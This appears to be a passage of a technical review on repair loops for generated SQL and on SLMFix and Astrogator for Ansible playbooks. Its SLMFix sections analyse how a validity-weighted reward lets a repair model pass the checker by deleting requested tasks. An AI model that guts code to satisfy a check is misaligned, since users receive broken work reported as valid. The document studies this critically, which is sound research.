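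The training stage that teaches correction raised accuracy only modestly, from 58.2% to 60.6% on BIRD and from 83.6% to 84.4% on Spider. LitE-SQL's headline score of 72.1% on BIRD comes from a test in which the researchers supplied the correct schema information instead of letting the system search for it. Knowing which columns matter therefore added 11.5 points, nearly five times the gain from learning to correct errors. Piao and colleagues note that queries that run but join the wrong table stay uncorrected.

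What the model receives after a failure also matters. Lee and Kim (2026), in *SafeQL*, compared the repair methods of several systems on all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the same first attempts for every method:

| What the model receives | Correct answers | Errors removed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 57.5% | | |
| A request to correct the query, without running it | 57.2% | 4% | 7.7 million |
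| The error message | 59.3% | 23% | 3.9 million |
| A report of the constraints the query violates | 62.9% | 44% | 19.6 million |
| The error message and examples of repairs (CHESS) | 62.6% | 69% | 6.7 million |
| The error message and examples matched to it (OpenSearch-SQL) | 62.0% | 63% | 3.8 million |
| SafeQL, without the model | 62.5% | 71% | 0 |
| SafeQL, with the model as a fallback | 63.3% | 83% | 1.3 million |

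The bare error message added 1.8 points, and richer feedback added 4.5 to 5.4. One reason is that queries that produce the same message can need different repairs. Lee and Kim show two queries that fail with an unknown-column error. In one, the column exists under a slightly different name, and in the other, it belongs to a second table that the query has to join.

SafeQL handles most failures inside the database, without a language model. It finds the faulty part of the parsed query and tries replacements: a similar table, column, function or value, or an additional join. It discards replacements with the wrong data type, tries those closest in meaning first, and stops at the first query that runs. It requests a new query from the model only after 100 unsuccessful steps. The search alone did about as well as the methods with richer feedback, which suggests that much of the repair from error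 feedback consists of finding the right name.

The differences among the better methods are small. The gap between 62.0% and 63.3% is about 20 questions. SafeQL's advantage is clearer when the first attempts are better. When OpenSearch-SQL wrote them, SafeQL raised accuracy from 64.2% to 69.4%, while bare error messages raised it to 65.6%.

### When a query returns nothing

The "errors" in the SafeQL table include queries that run but return no rows. Many systems treat an empty result as a failure because it often comes from a small mistake:

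```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'oslo';
```

The table stores `Oslo` with a capital letter, so the query finds nobody. An empty result can also come from a join on unrelated columns or from a condition that is too strict. Shen and colleagues tested a rule under which the model writes a new query if the first one fails to run, returns nothing, or returns missing values. The rule flagged 47% of the wrong queries from MAC-SQL with GPT-3.5, far more than execution errors alone would. The model repaired only 23% of the flagged queries.

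But if the user asks which customers live in Tromsø, an empty result is correct, because none do. As with a `grep` search that correctly finds nothing, the loop then sends a correct query back for repair. The model may drop the condition and list all four customers. SafeQL's search could replace `'Tromsø'` with another city in the column, just as it would correctly replace `'oslo'` with `'Oslo'`, and return the customers who live there. Either way, the user gets a list of names with no sign that none of them live in Tromsø. Lee and Kim note that an empty result isn't always wrong. They count it as an error because many benchmarks do, and they let users choose which kinds of error SafeQL repairs.

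An empty result is a more reliable sign of a wrong query on some question sets than on others. Shen and colleagues' repair system, MapleDoctor, also flags empty results as suspicious. In four runs on BIRD, it flagged 232 queries for this reason, and all of them were wrong. In six runs on Spider, it flagged 139, of which 88 were correct. This is probably because BIRD's questions almost always have an answer in the data, while some of Spider's don't. Each Spider run had 13 to 16 false alarms, so the same few questions probably caused them each time.

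Someone querying a real database doesn't know which benchmark it resembles. Checking whether the value occurs in the column doesn't show whether an empty result is a mistake, because neither `oslo` nor `Tromsø` occurs there. A safer loop would return the empty result along with the cities in the table, so the user can judge.

### Repairs that break correct queries

The Tromsø example is one case of a general problem. Shen and colleagues took five basic repair methods from existing systems and applied them to the queries that MAC-SQL had written with GPT-3.5 for BIRD, of which 690 were wrong:

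| Which queries the model rewrites | Additional information | Wrong queries fixed | Correct queries broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fail or return nothing or missing values | Error message | 75 | 4 |
| All | None | 140 | 47 |
| All | Result of running the query | 148 | 49 |
| All | Result and valid column values | 161 | 53 |
| All | Examples for questions about highest or lowest values | 137 | 55 |

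The best method fixed 23% of the wrong queries and broke 8% of the correct ones. Results and column values helped a little. Rewriting only the suspicious queries was by far the safest but fixed the fewest.

In one case, the additional information led the model to break a correct query. The query counted the members who live in the state of Maryland, using the condition `state = 'Maryland'`. The feedback included the fact that `Maryland` also appears in the `city` column. The model treated this as a correction and changed the condition to `city = 'Maryland'`. The new query is valid and returns a number, so a second round would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

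The repair steps in some complete systems break more queries than they fix. Shen and colleagues ran DIN-SQL's original repair step, which reviews every query without running it, on BIRD. It fixed 61 queries and broke 113. MapleDoctor first tries predefined rules, such as replacing `=` with `IN` when a subquery returns several values. It calls the language model only when the rules leave more than one option or the result looks suspicious. Across ten combinations of system, model and benchmark, MapleDoctor fixed 727 queries and broke 75, while the systems' own repair steps fixed 424 and broke 250. The language model's rewrites accounted for 72 of the 75 queries MapleDoctor broke, and the rules accounted for the other 3.

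### Finding errors without a message

When a wrong query runs without an error message, something else has to identify it. One approach gives the model a list of typical errors to look for. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) expands Shen and colleagues' list to 31 types in nine categories. When a query fails, one model uses the list to plan a correction, and another writes the new query. With Claude 3 Opus, the system answered 95 of 100 questions from Spider correctly, compared with 85 without the correction loop.

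That gain is probably larger than a user would see. According to the paper's description of its method, the loop starts when a query's result differs from the reference answer, which a real user doesn't have. A diagram in the same paper shows the loop starting when the query fails to run. But 95 to 99% of the queries were already valid, so failed runs could hardly account for ten additional correct answers, and the loop seems to have used the reference answers to identify wrong queries.

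ErrorLLM, the system that Hong and colleagues built, has to find this out for itself. It works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules compare the query with the schema and the data. One rule, for instance, looks for values that don't occur in the column.
2. A model with 7 billion parameters reads the question, the schema and the query and names the errors it finds. Its vocabulary has a special token for each of 12 error types and one for "no error", and it can output nothing else.
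3. If either step finds an error, GPT-4o locates the faulty part and rewrites the query.

The researchers trained the detector on both correct queries they had deliberately damaged and real mistakes. An assistant model labelled the real mistakes, and the researchers kept a label only if the assistant's corrected query returned the right result. The detector performed much worse when trained without the real mistakes.

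They then compared several ways of detecting and correcting errors in GPT-4o's queries for BIRD, of which 55.9% were correct. Precision is the share of flagged queries that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that a method flags:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL's repair step, based on execution | 100% | 3.0% | 57.1% |
| DIN-SQL's self-correction | 61.9% | 30.3% | 58.2% |
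| SQLFixAgent | 76.7% | 70.6% | 58.7% |
| ErrorLLM | 80.1% | 76.2% | 66.2% |

The strongest competitor, SHARE, reached 64.1%. Hong and colleagues express the gain from any such method with a formula, here in simplified notation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{T f - F b}{N}$$

*T* is the number of wrong queries the method flags, and *f* is the share of these flagged queries it fixes. *F* is the number of correct queries it flags by mistake, and *b* is the share of these it breaks. *N* is the total number of queries.

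Out of 1,534 queries (*N*), ErrorLLM correctly flagged 516 as wrong (*T*) and repaired 53.9% of them (*f*), or about 278. Its precision of 80.1% implies about 128 false alarms (*F*), which are correct queries flagged as wrong. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points, or 159 queries, so the system must have broken about 119 of those 128. The same calculation for DIN-SQL's self-correction gives 162 repaired queries and 126 false alarms, nearly all of which ended in a broken query.

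False alarms therefore do a lot of harm. They also become more common as the first attempts improve, because there are more correct queries to flag, while fewer wrong ones remain to fix. Hong and colleagues repeated the test on queries from OpenSearch-SQL, 71.4% of which were correct. ErrorLLM raised this figure by 0.9 points, but SQLFixAgent lowered it by 2.6 points, SHARE by 5.3 and DIN-SQL's self-correction by 10.1.

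*NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) is a benchmark dedicated to such errors. It contains 999 wrong queries that models wrote for BIRD. Experts sorted the errors into nine categories. ErrorLLM's small detector did about as well as much larger commercial models in seven of them, but it found no errors in the other two, subqueries and operators, because it has no tokens for them.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

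Knowing the type of error doesn't show which part of the query to change. *Why, Where, How* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called taxonomy-guided error grounding (TEG). TEG starts with a query known to be wrong and a diagnosis of the error. Fixed rules translate the diagnosis into an instruction to replace, remove, insert or restructure something. If the instruction is to replace or remove, TEG also hides the suspicious parts of the query behind a placeholder.

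In the shop example, if the diagnosis were a wrong aggregate function, TEG would hide `COUNT(*)`. The model would get the question, the schema and the rest of the query, with a gap to fill. It couldn't copy the original expression, though it could still generate it again. TEG also rephrases the question up to three times and generates a candidate query from each version. It runs the candidates, prefers those that return rows, and has a model choose or rewrite one. If a query has several errors, TEG handles them one at a time.

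The main test used queries with a single error from *NL2SQL-BUGs*. In this version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the type of error first, and different models then wrote the corrections. These are the shares of queries they corrected:

| Model that corrects the query | Asked directly | ErrorLLM's method | TEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.8% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
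| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |

The predicted error type matched the experts' label for only 52.7% of the queries, yet using predicted instead of correct labels lowered TEG's score by at most 4.6 points. Hiding the faulty part seems to matter more for small models. With Qwen2.5-7B and correct labels, TEG's score fell from 47.3% to 40.9% when the faulty part was not hidden. With Opus 4.8 and correct labels, ErrorLLM's method scored slightly higher than TEG, at 73.6% against 72.7%.

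The percentages are for a set of 110 queries, so TEG's lead over ErrorLLM's method with Opus 4.8 is five queries. Part of that lead arises because TEG tries to correct a query even when Opus finds no error, while ErrorLLM's method leaves it unchanged. Every query in this test is wrong, so trying again can only help. In ordinary use, many of the queries in which Opus finds no error would be correct, and trying to correct them would bring back the breakage that Hong and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues didn't test TEG on correct queries.

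Queries with several errors are harder to repair. With Qwen2.5-7B and correct labels, TEG fixed 47.3% of the queries with one error, 36.7% of those with two and 29.6% of those with three or more. TEG took an average of 42.9 seconds of model time per query, compared with 3.3 seconds for a direct request.

Another approach avoids the need for a diagnosis by letting the model look at the data while it is still writing the query. *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to run trial queries as part of its reasoning. After each one, the model gets back the column names and up to three rows, or the error message. On the shop's data, a trial query that lists the name and order number for each row of the join would show Ada twice, which can't be seen from the number 3 alone. On BIRD, this model reached 64.9%, 2.6 points more than a version that reasoned without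 running anything, and syntax errors fell from 4.5% to 1.9%. In a large table, though, the three rows returned may not include a duplicate.

### Wrong reference answers and current scores

All these scores depend on reference queries that people wrote, and many of those are wrong. Shen and colleagues studied 12,340 generated queries and found that the benchmarks had wrongly marked 1,905 of them (15.4%) as incorrect. In about half of these cases the reference query was wrong, and in most of the others the question allowed more than one answer.

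In each of the four runs on BIRD, the researchers found 158 to 179 faulty reference queries, which is 10 to 12% of the questions. One question asks for the fastest driver, but the database stores speeds as text, so `91.610` sorts above `257.320`, and the reference query is wrong. The true number of faulty references is probably higher, because the researchers checked only questions where the generated query and the reference disagreed. If both contained the same mistake, the benchmark counted the answer as correct. Chaturvedi and colleagues avoided BIRD because of its faulty references and tested only on Spider and its variants, although Spider has them too, at roughly half the rate.

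A system that answered every BIRD question correctly would therefore score only about 90%. The best BIRD results in the studies here are around 72 to 73%, from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models are probably closer to 90%.

The most recent model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 4.8, which was tested on repairing queries, not on writing them. It failed to correct more than a third of the queries without help, even though each had a single error and the model was told that the query was wrong. Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better. But when a wrong query returns a plausible number, nothing alerts the user or the repair loop to the error.

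## SLMFix: a small repair model trained on checker feedback

Most of the repair loops so far send the errors back to a large model, often the one that wrote the faulty code. SLMFix instead sends them to a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained only to repair code. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published the first version of *SLMFix* in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested the method on Ansible, Bash, SQL and Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

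SLMFix has by far its largest effect on low-resource languages, which have little public code to learn from. On Ansible, it raises the share of GPT-5.4 mini's playbooks that pass the checker from 25.0% to 92.5%. Some of the repaired playbooks pass only because the small model deleted the tasks that the checker flagged.

### One check and one repair

The system works in four steps:

1. A large model writes a program from the request. It can be any model, and it needs no extra training.
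2. A static checker for the language looks for errors.
3. If it finds none, SLMFix returns the program unchanged.
4. If it finds some, the small model receives the request, the program and the list of errors, and writes a new version. SLMFix returns this version without checking it again.

The researchers chose a small model because correcting a program should be easier than writing one, and because a small model takes little computing time to train. All their experiments took about 100 hours of computing time on two graphics cards. Without such training, small models struggle to revise their own code, as Cho, Kang and colleagues found in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*.

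The repair step is also fast. Qwen3-Coder 30B took 60.3 seconds to write 596 playbooks. SLMFix added 8.2 seconds, while asking Qwen3-Coder to correct its own errors added 72.9 seconds.

### What each checker accepts

A pass means something different in each language, because the checkers differ in how much they look at:

| Language | Checker | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ansible | Astrogator, a program that analyses playbooks without running them | Broken structure, undefined variables, and missing, conflicting or wrongly typed module arguments |
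| Bash | ShellCheck, counting only syntax errors | Broken grammar |
| SQL | Running the query on a database rebuilt from the schema | Broken grammar, and tables or columns that don't exist |
| Lean | Lean's own parser | Mainly broken grammar |

A Bash command with an invented option therefore passes, but a playbook with an invented module argument fails. In the first version of *SLMFix*, the SQL check parsed the query and looked up every table and column name in the schema, without running the query.

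### Training data from twenty examples

For each language, the researchers picked 20 requests with correct programs to cover most of the language's common functions. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then each wrote ten programs per request. Many of these contained errors for the small model to repair. The resulting training sets have 349 to 781 programs per language.

Finding the Ansible examples took more work, because the researchers knew of no public dataset. They downloaded 37,269 repositories from Ansible Galaxy and extracted 74,497 playbooks. Removing duplicates and playbooks with undefined variables left 33,558, and further filtering left 616. GPT-4o mini wrote a short request for each, and the researchers inspected the requests by hand. Twenty of the playbooks became the training examples and the other 596 the test set.

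### The reward

The small model learns by reinforcement learning. It writes a repair, receives a score, and training makes repairs with high scores more likely. In simplified notation, the score for program *i* is:

$$r_i = (1-p)\,v_i + p\,s_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the program passes the checker and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity *s<sub>i</sub>* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program matches a reference solution. The weight *p* is the share of programs in the current training batch that pass. Validity counts for most of the score when few programs pass, and the weight shifts to similarity as more of them do.

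The researchers use similarity to the reference as a substitute for tests, which are expensive to write. The measure depends on the language:

- **Ansible:** for each task in the reference, the share of its arguments that appear with the same value in the corresponding task of the generated playbook, averaged over all tasks and plays.
- **Bash:** the same idea, applied to the options of each command.
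- **SQL:** one divided by the number of edits that turn the structure of the generated query into that of the reference.
- **Lean:** the average overlap in words, declarations and proof steps.

Suppose half of the programs in a batch pass, so *p* is 0.5. A valid program with a similarity of only 0.2 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An invalid program with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. At this stage of training, a valid program that has little to do with the request scores higher than a nearly correct one with a single wrong argument.

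Once *p* rises above about 0.59, the invalid program earns more than the valid one. With *p* at 0.9, the valid program earns 0.28 and the invalid one 0.81. In theory, the small model first learns to get programs past the checker and then to keep them close to the reference.

In practice, the second stage is weaker than this example suggests, because similarity scores on Ansible are low, averaging about 0.3 for the large models' playbooks. A repair that makes a playbook valid but drops part of it, lowering its similarity from 0.3 to 0.2, earns more than the faulty original until *p* reaches 0.91. A repair that fixes the error and keeps everything earns still more, but only if the small model can write it.

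The revised version also "clamps" *p* at 0.5 to avoid giving too much weight to syntax. For this to work, *p* must never fall below 0.5, so that validity counts for at most half of the score.

To prevent such shortcuts, *Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that almost work and adds a term based on static analysis that discourages unsafe shortcuts during training.

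### Results in four languages

The researchers compared SLMFix with several alternatives. In self-correction, the large model receives the checker's errors and revises its own program. Another method puts five example programs in the prompt and makes no repair. Self-Edit is an older way of training a small repair model, which learns to copy correct programs. These are the shares of GPT-5.4 mini's programs that pass the checker:

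| Method | Ansible | Bash | SQL | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini alone | 25.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| Self-correction | 36.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 71.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Self-Edit | 59.2% | 100% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| SLMFix | 92.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 89.9% |

On Ansible, SLMFix beats every alternative by a wide margin for all five large models in the study, reaching between 92.5% and 96.9%. The SLMFix figures are averages over three training runs.

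Self-correction has a higher pass rate than SLMFix in some of the paper's results, although the paper states that SLMFix has the highest pass rate for every language and model. On SQL, self-correction is better for four of the five models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it is slightly better on Bash and SQL and clearly better on Lean.

SLMFix fixed more than half of the Bash errors, as the paper says, but the five models' commands contained only about 20 errors in total. It fixed about 39% of the SQL errors, pooled over the five models, although the paper also puts that share at more than half. With so few errors in either language, a trained repair model adds little, and a second attempt by the large model does about as well.

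### Is scarce training data the reason?

The researchers explain the gap between the languages by the amount of training data. The web is full of Bash and SQL, but it has much less Ansible and Lean, so models know these two less well. If this is right, a newer and larger model, which has seen more of everything, should do better than an older and smaller one in both. These are the pass rates without any repair:

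| Model | Ansible | Bash | SQL | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 45.3% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.6% | 98.5% | 95.7% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 59.4% | 100% | 98.7% | 9.6% |

The results on Lean fit the scarce-data explanation, with GPT-5.4 mini far ahead and the two oldest models last. On Ansible the order is almost exactly reversed. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model, passes least often, and two models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters pass more than twice as often. Scarce data can't explain this, since GPT-5.4 mini has very likely learned more about Ansible than DeepSeek-Coder has.

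Part of the gap between Bash and Ansible comes from the checkers. The first version of the study also tested much smaller models. Llama 3.2 1B wrote valid Bash 97.1% of the time but solved only 12% of the requests in the benchmark of Westenfelder and colleagues. The two sets of requests differ, but a check that almost everything passes is a poor measure of how well a model knows the language. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, passed only 64.4% of the time on SQL, where the checker also tests names, and 19.6% on Ansible.

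The SQL prompts also include the database schema, so the model can copy the table and column names. The Ansible prompts are only one or two sentences long, so the model has to rely on its training for each module's arguments. Nekrasov and colleagues tested a similar difference with Terraform, where supplying the schema more than doubled the pass rate.

Neither point explains why GPT-5.4 mini does worse on Ansible than older models, which were tested with the same checker and prompts. It may write longer playbooks, with more places for an error. It may also use correct Ansible features that this checker doesn't support. The effect of the five examples hints at this second explanation. They raised GPT-5.4 mini from 25.0% to 71.3% but DeepSeek-Coder only from 59.4% to 61.9%. Since all the examples had passed the checker, they may have shown GPT-5.4 mini what style of playbook passes.

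### Valid programs and correct programs

Besides the pass rate, the study has two measures of whether a program does its task. On Ansible, it reports the similarity to the reference. On SQL, it also runs a suite of tests that compares the results of the generated query with those of the reference on several databases. SLMFix changes both very little:

| Model | Ansible similarity, alone | With SLMFix | SQL tests passed, alone | With SLMFix |
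|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.324 | 0.307 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.296 | 0.322 | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.289 | 0.311 | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.310 | 0.338 | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.332 | 0.341 | 58.7% | 59.0% |

The kinds of error explain the SQL result. Only about 7 of GPT-5.4 mini's 1,034 queries failed the check, but about 335 failed the tests. Repairing every error the database reports would have raised the share of correct queries by less than one percentage point. Putting five examples in the prompt helped more, raising that share to 70.6%.

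On Ansible, GPT-5.4 mini is the only model whose playbooks became less similar to the reference after SLMFix, although its pass rate rose by 67.5 points. Self-correction lowered the similarity further, to 0.284, while five examples in the prompt raised it to 0.357. Examples may be the better choice for a strong model, even though fewer playbooks pass. The researchers didn't test examples and SLMFix together.

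The similarity after repair also depends little on the original program. In both versions of the study, playbooks from models of very different quality scored 0.20 to 0.33 before repair and 0.31 to 0.40 after. This suggests that the small model often writes its own playbook and keeps only part of the original. This improves weak playbooks but can make strong ones worse.

The researchers did not run the repaired playbooks. They had an Ansible benchmark with real tests, built by Councilman and colleagues, but used it only to assess the similarity score.

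### How far to trust the similarity score

The researchers compared the score with tests to see whether it could replace them. They counted a program as correct if its similarity was at least 0.8.

For SQL, the SLMFix paper compared the score with test results on 500 queries, 100 from each large model, and the two agreed on 76% of them. The score rejected more than a third of the correct queries, because the same question can often be answered by several correct queries that look different. It accepted only 2 of the 170 wrong queries.

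For Ansible, SLMFix compared the score with test results on 1,260 playbooks. The two agreed on 84.2%, a higher rate than for SQL, but 1,028 of the playbooks failed their tests, so calling every playbook wrong would have matched the tests on 81.6%. The score recognised only 38.4% of the correct playbooks. Of the 145 playbooks with a similarity of at least 0.8, 56 failed their tests.

One reason is that requests leave many details open. For example, one test request is for a user group, a user and a private directory for that user, but includes no names. In the reference, the user is named `k3suser`. This name can't be inferred from the request, so a model loses points for every argument that contains it, however good its playbook is.

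The researchers conclude that the score is too strict to replace tests fully, and list this as a limitation. The low ceiling can also make the score a poor training reward. If a good playbook and a poor one both score around 0.2 because neither guessed the right names, the reward gives almost no information about which one does the task.

### What happens with validity as the only reward

To find out what each half of the reward contributes, the researchers trained the small model on each half alone. They then used it to repair Ansible playbooks from two weak models. The figures for unrepaired playbooks come from the same version of the study:

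| Training | Valid, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Similarity | Valid, Llama 3.2 1B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.6% | 0.20 | 19.0% | 0.23 |
| Validity only | 99.0% | 0.21 | 99.5% | 0.24 |
| Similarity only | 22.5% | 0.40 | 19.6% | 0.36 |
| Both (SLMFix) | 94.3% | 0.35 | 92.8% | 0.36 |

When the repair model is rewarded only for validity, almost every playbook passes the checker, but on average the playbooks are no closer to the reference than before the repair. Rewarding only similarity to the reference produces the closest matches, but about four in five playbooks still fail the check.

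The combined reward lowers validity by about 5 to 7 points and recovers most of the similarity. It's a reasonable compromise, and for Llama's playbooks similarity doesn't drop at all. The exact numbers may not apply to the current system, because the revised paper repeats them from the first version, which used a different training algorithm and didn't clamp *p*.

The researchers also trained the small model to write playbooks directly from the request, with the same reward. Only 48.8% of those playbooks passed, which supports their view that a model of this size is better at repairing playbooks than at writing them.

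### Repairs that delete tasks

The revised paper prints three cases in which the repair made a playbook worse. In the first, the request was to set up a test environment by modifying the hosts file, updating the package list on Debian machines and making sure that the download tool wget is installed. This is the large model's playbook, slightly shortened, with different task names and some settings in a different order:

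```yaml
- hosts: all
  become: true
  gather_facts: true
  tasks:
    - name: Add the test host
      ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
        line: "127.0.0.1 test.local"
        insertafter: EOF
        path: /etc/hosts
        state: present
    - name: Refresh the package list
      ansible.builtin.apt:
        update_cache: true
      when: ansible_facts.os_family == "Debian"
    - name: Install wget
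      ansible.builtin.package:
        name: wget
        state: present
```

The checker rejected it, and the small model returned this, with the same kinds of changes:

```yaml
- hosts: all
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: Add the test host
      lineinfile:
        line: "127.0.0.1 test.local"
        path: /etc/hosts
        state: present
```

The new playbook is valid, but the repair removed two of the three tasks. The original playbook's error was reported, but if somebody runs this one, Ansible adds the line and reports success even though wget is still missing.

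A rough calculation shows how the reward treats such a case. The reference for this request also has three tasks, one for each part of the request. Counting only module arguments, the original matches one of eight arguments in the first task and all of them in the other two, which gives a similarity of about 0.71. The shortened version matches the same single argument and nothing else, which gives about 0.04. The rewards are then:

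| Repair | Similarity | Reward at *p* = 0.5 | Reward at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original returned unchanged, still invalid | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Two tasks deleted, valid | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| All three tasks kept, valid | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The model always gets the highest reward for keeping all the tasks and fixing the error. But if it can't find the error, then at *p* = 0.5 it gets a higher reward for deleting two thirds of the playbook than for leaving it unchanged. The reward discourages this only later in training, when most programs already pass, and by then the model may have learned to delete tasks.

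The second case is the request for a group, a user and a private directory. The original playbook had four tasks, which created the group, the user and the directory and set the home directory's permissions. The repaired version has one. It keeps the title of the task that created the group, but instead of using Ansible's group module, it writes the line `mygroup: myuser` into `/etc/group`, where Linux lists its groups. Entries in that file have four fields separated by colons, so Linux wouldn't recognise this one as a group. The playbook also doesn't create the user or the directory.

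The reward separates a full repair from the useless one even less here. The request left the names open, so the complete original had a similarity of only about 0.23 by the same rough count. At *p* = 0.5, a full repair would earn 0.62 and the useless one 0.50.

The third request was to set up and configure Docker, the container software, on the local machine. The original installed two packages, started the Docker service and set it to start at every boot. The repaired version installs one package and omits both service steps. It also replaces the general `package` module, which uses whatever package manager the system has, with `apt`, which works only on Debian-based systems.

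The paper doesn't report how often such repairs happen. The average similarity of GPT-5.4 mini's playbooks fell by only 0.017, so complete losses like these can't be typical. But a playbook that lost one task of five would barely change the average.

### Were the rejected playbooks wrong?

These three cases raise a doubt about the pass rate. Astrogator handles only a subset of Ansible, so a playbook that uses anything outside it fails the check even if Ansible would run it. The paper doesn't include the checker's errors for the three original playbooks, but Ansible's documentation shows whether those playbooks use the language correctly.

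The first example appears to match Ansible's documentation. *Playbook Keywords* lists `become` and `gather_facts` as settings a play accepts. Ansible's page for `lineinfile` lists all the options used, including `insertafter: EOF`, and allows both the module's short and full names. Ansible's guide to conditions has an example that tests for the Debian family in nearly the same way.

The Docker playbook looks valid too. It passes its two package names to the `package` module as a list stored in a variable. According to Ansible, the module accepts a list if the underlying package manager does, and apt does.

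The second original is harder to judge. It defines four variables for the names and paths, and it's valid only if they are under a `vars` line. If they are directly in the play, Ansible would also reject it, so the checker was right.

So in at least two of the three cases, the checker probably rejected a correct playbook, and the repair deleted working tasks. This is an inference from the documentation, because nobody has published a run of these playbooks. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate bad repairs, so the cases don't show how common false rejections are.

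Other evidence suggests that they may be common. Filtering cut the Ansible dataset from 33,558 playbooks to 616, and this checker was one of the filters. The paper doesn't include the share that each filter removed. But people had published these playbooks for others to use, so if the checker removed most of them, it rejects most real Ansible code.

GPT-5.4 mini's low starting score is further evidence of this. In tests by Councilman and colleagues, only 2 of 210 playbooks from GPT-4, an older model from the same company, had syntax errors. Their checker doesn't support shell commands, blocks (groups of tasks) or handlers (tasks that run only when another task reports a change), and it needs a handwritten definition for every module. A model that knows Ansible well would be more likely to use such features.

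The same tests also provide evidence against this doubt, since the full system rejected only 18 of 334 working playbooks for using unsupported features. That rate, about 5%, is far too low to explain why three quarters of GPT-5.4 mini's playbooks failed. But the tests used short tasks of a kind the system was built for, while the playbooks in the new study come from a much wider range of code. GPT-4's problems also went beyond syntax errors, since 65 of its 210 playbooks failed when they ran, and static checks can catch some of the errors that cause such failures.

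A simple, direct test would be to run the 447 playbooks from GPT-5.4 mini that the checker rejected, as Hassan and colleagues did with theirs, and count how many work. If many do, part of the rise from 25.0% to 92.5% came from playbooks that the small model cut down to fit the checker, and users would have been better off with the originals.

Anyone who builds a similar system could also compare each repair with its original. If the repaired playbook has fewer tasks, it should go to a person, or back to the large model with the error message.

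The researchers also list the need for a checker as a limitation, since somebody may have to write one by hand for a language like Ansible. Ansible also keeps adding modules, and until somebody writes a definition for a new one, the checker will reject correct playbooks that use it and send them for repair.

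## Astrogator: checking a playbook against what the user asked for

*SLMFix* uses only Astrogator's static checks. The full system, which Councilman and colleagues presented in July 2025, also works out what a playbook would do to a machine and compares that with the user's request. It does this without running the playbook, and it can find mistakes that produce no error message. But it needs a precise version of the request, which the user has to read and confirm.

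In a test on 1,260 generated playbooks, Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the wrong ones. One in five of the playbooks it accepted was wrong, mostly because the playbook relied on an assumption that didn't hold.

### Two sets of programs

Councilman and colleagues describe the problem with two sets, here in simplified notation. *U* contains every playbook the user would accept, and *S* contains every playbook that meets a formal specification of the request. A program can test whether a playbook is in *S*, but only the user can decide whether it is in *U*.

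*S* is usually wider, because a specification leaves details open. For a request to clone a repository from GitHub, some generated playbooks just call Ansible's git module, while others install git first. Both meet the specification. A user who can't give Ansible administrator rights would accept only the first, and a user whose server has no git needs the second, because the module fails without it.

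The researchers keep the specification wide on purpose. To settle the question in advance, the user would have to mention git, and many users don't know that the module depends on it. The aim is for *S* to include everything the user would accept:

$$U \subseteq S$$

If this holds, a playbook outside *S* is certainly wrong, but one inside *S* may still be wrong in a detail the specification left open. Astrogator therefore also lists what the playbook assumes or does beyond the specification, so the user can object.

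### Following one request through

One of the test requests is to install numpy on systems based on Debian and Red Hat. Suppose a model answers with this task:

```yaml
- name: Install numpy
  ansible.builtin.package:
    name: numpy
    state: present
```

The check then works as follows:

1. Someone restates the request in Astrogator's formal query language: `if os is Debian based or os is RedHat based then install numpy`. The user confirms that this is what they meant. Here `numpy` is a description of the software, so the user doesn't need to know any package names.
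2. Astrogator translates the query into a small internal language that describes changes to a machine's files, users, packages and so on. A handmade knowledge base supplies the facts that the query omits, such as Debian's package name, `python3-numpy`.
3. It translates the playbook into the same language, using a handwritten definition of each module.
4. A symbolic interpreter simulates both. It uses placeholders for whatever it doesn't know about the machine. When a condition depends on a placeholder, it follows both branches and records what each one assumes. The result is a list of cases, each with a starting state and the changes made from there.
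5. For every case of the query, Astrogator looks for a case of the playbook with a compatible starting state and at least the same changes.

The playbook above never checks the operating system, so its only case installs `numpy` on any machine. The query's Debian case requires `python3-numpy`, so Astrogator rejects the playbook.

Running the playbook would also have revealed this mistake, but only on Debian, since it would have succeeded on Red Hat. In the study, none of the 60 playbooks for this request worked on all the test machines, and Astrogator rejected all 60.

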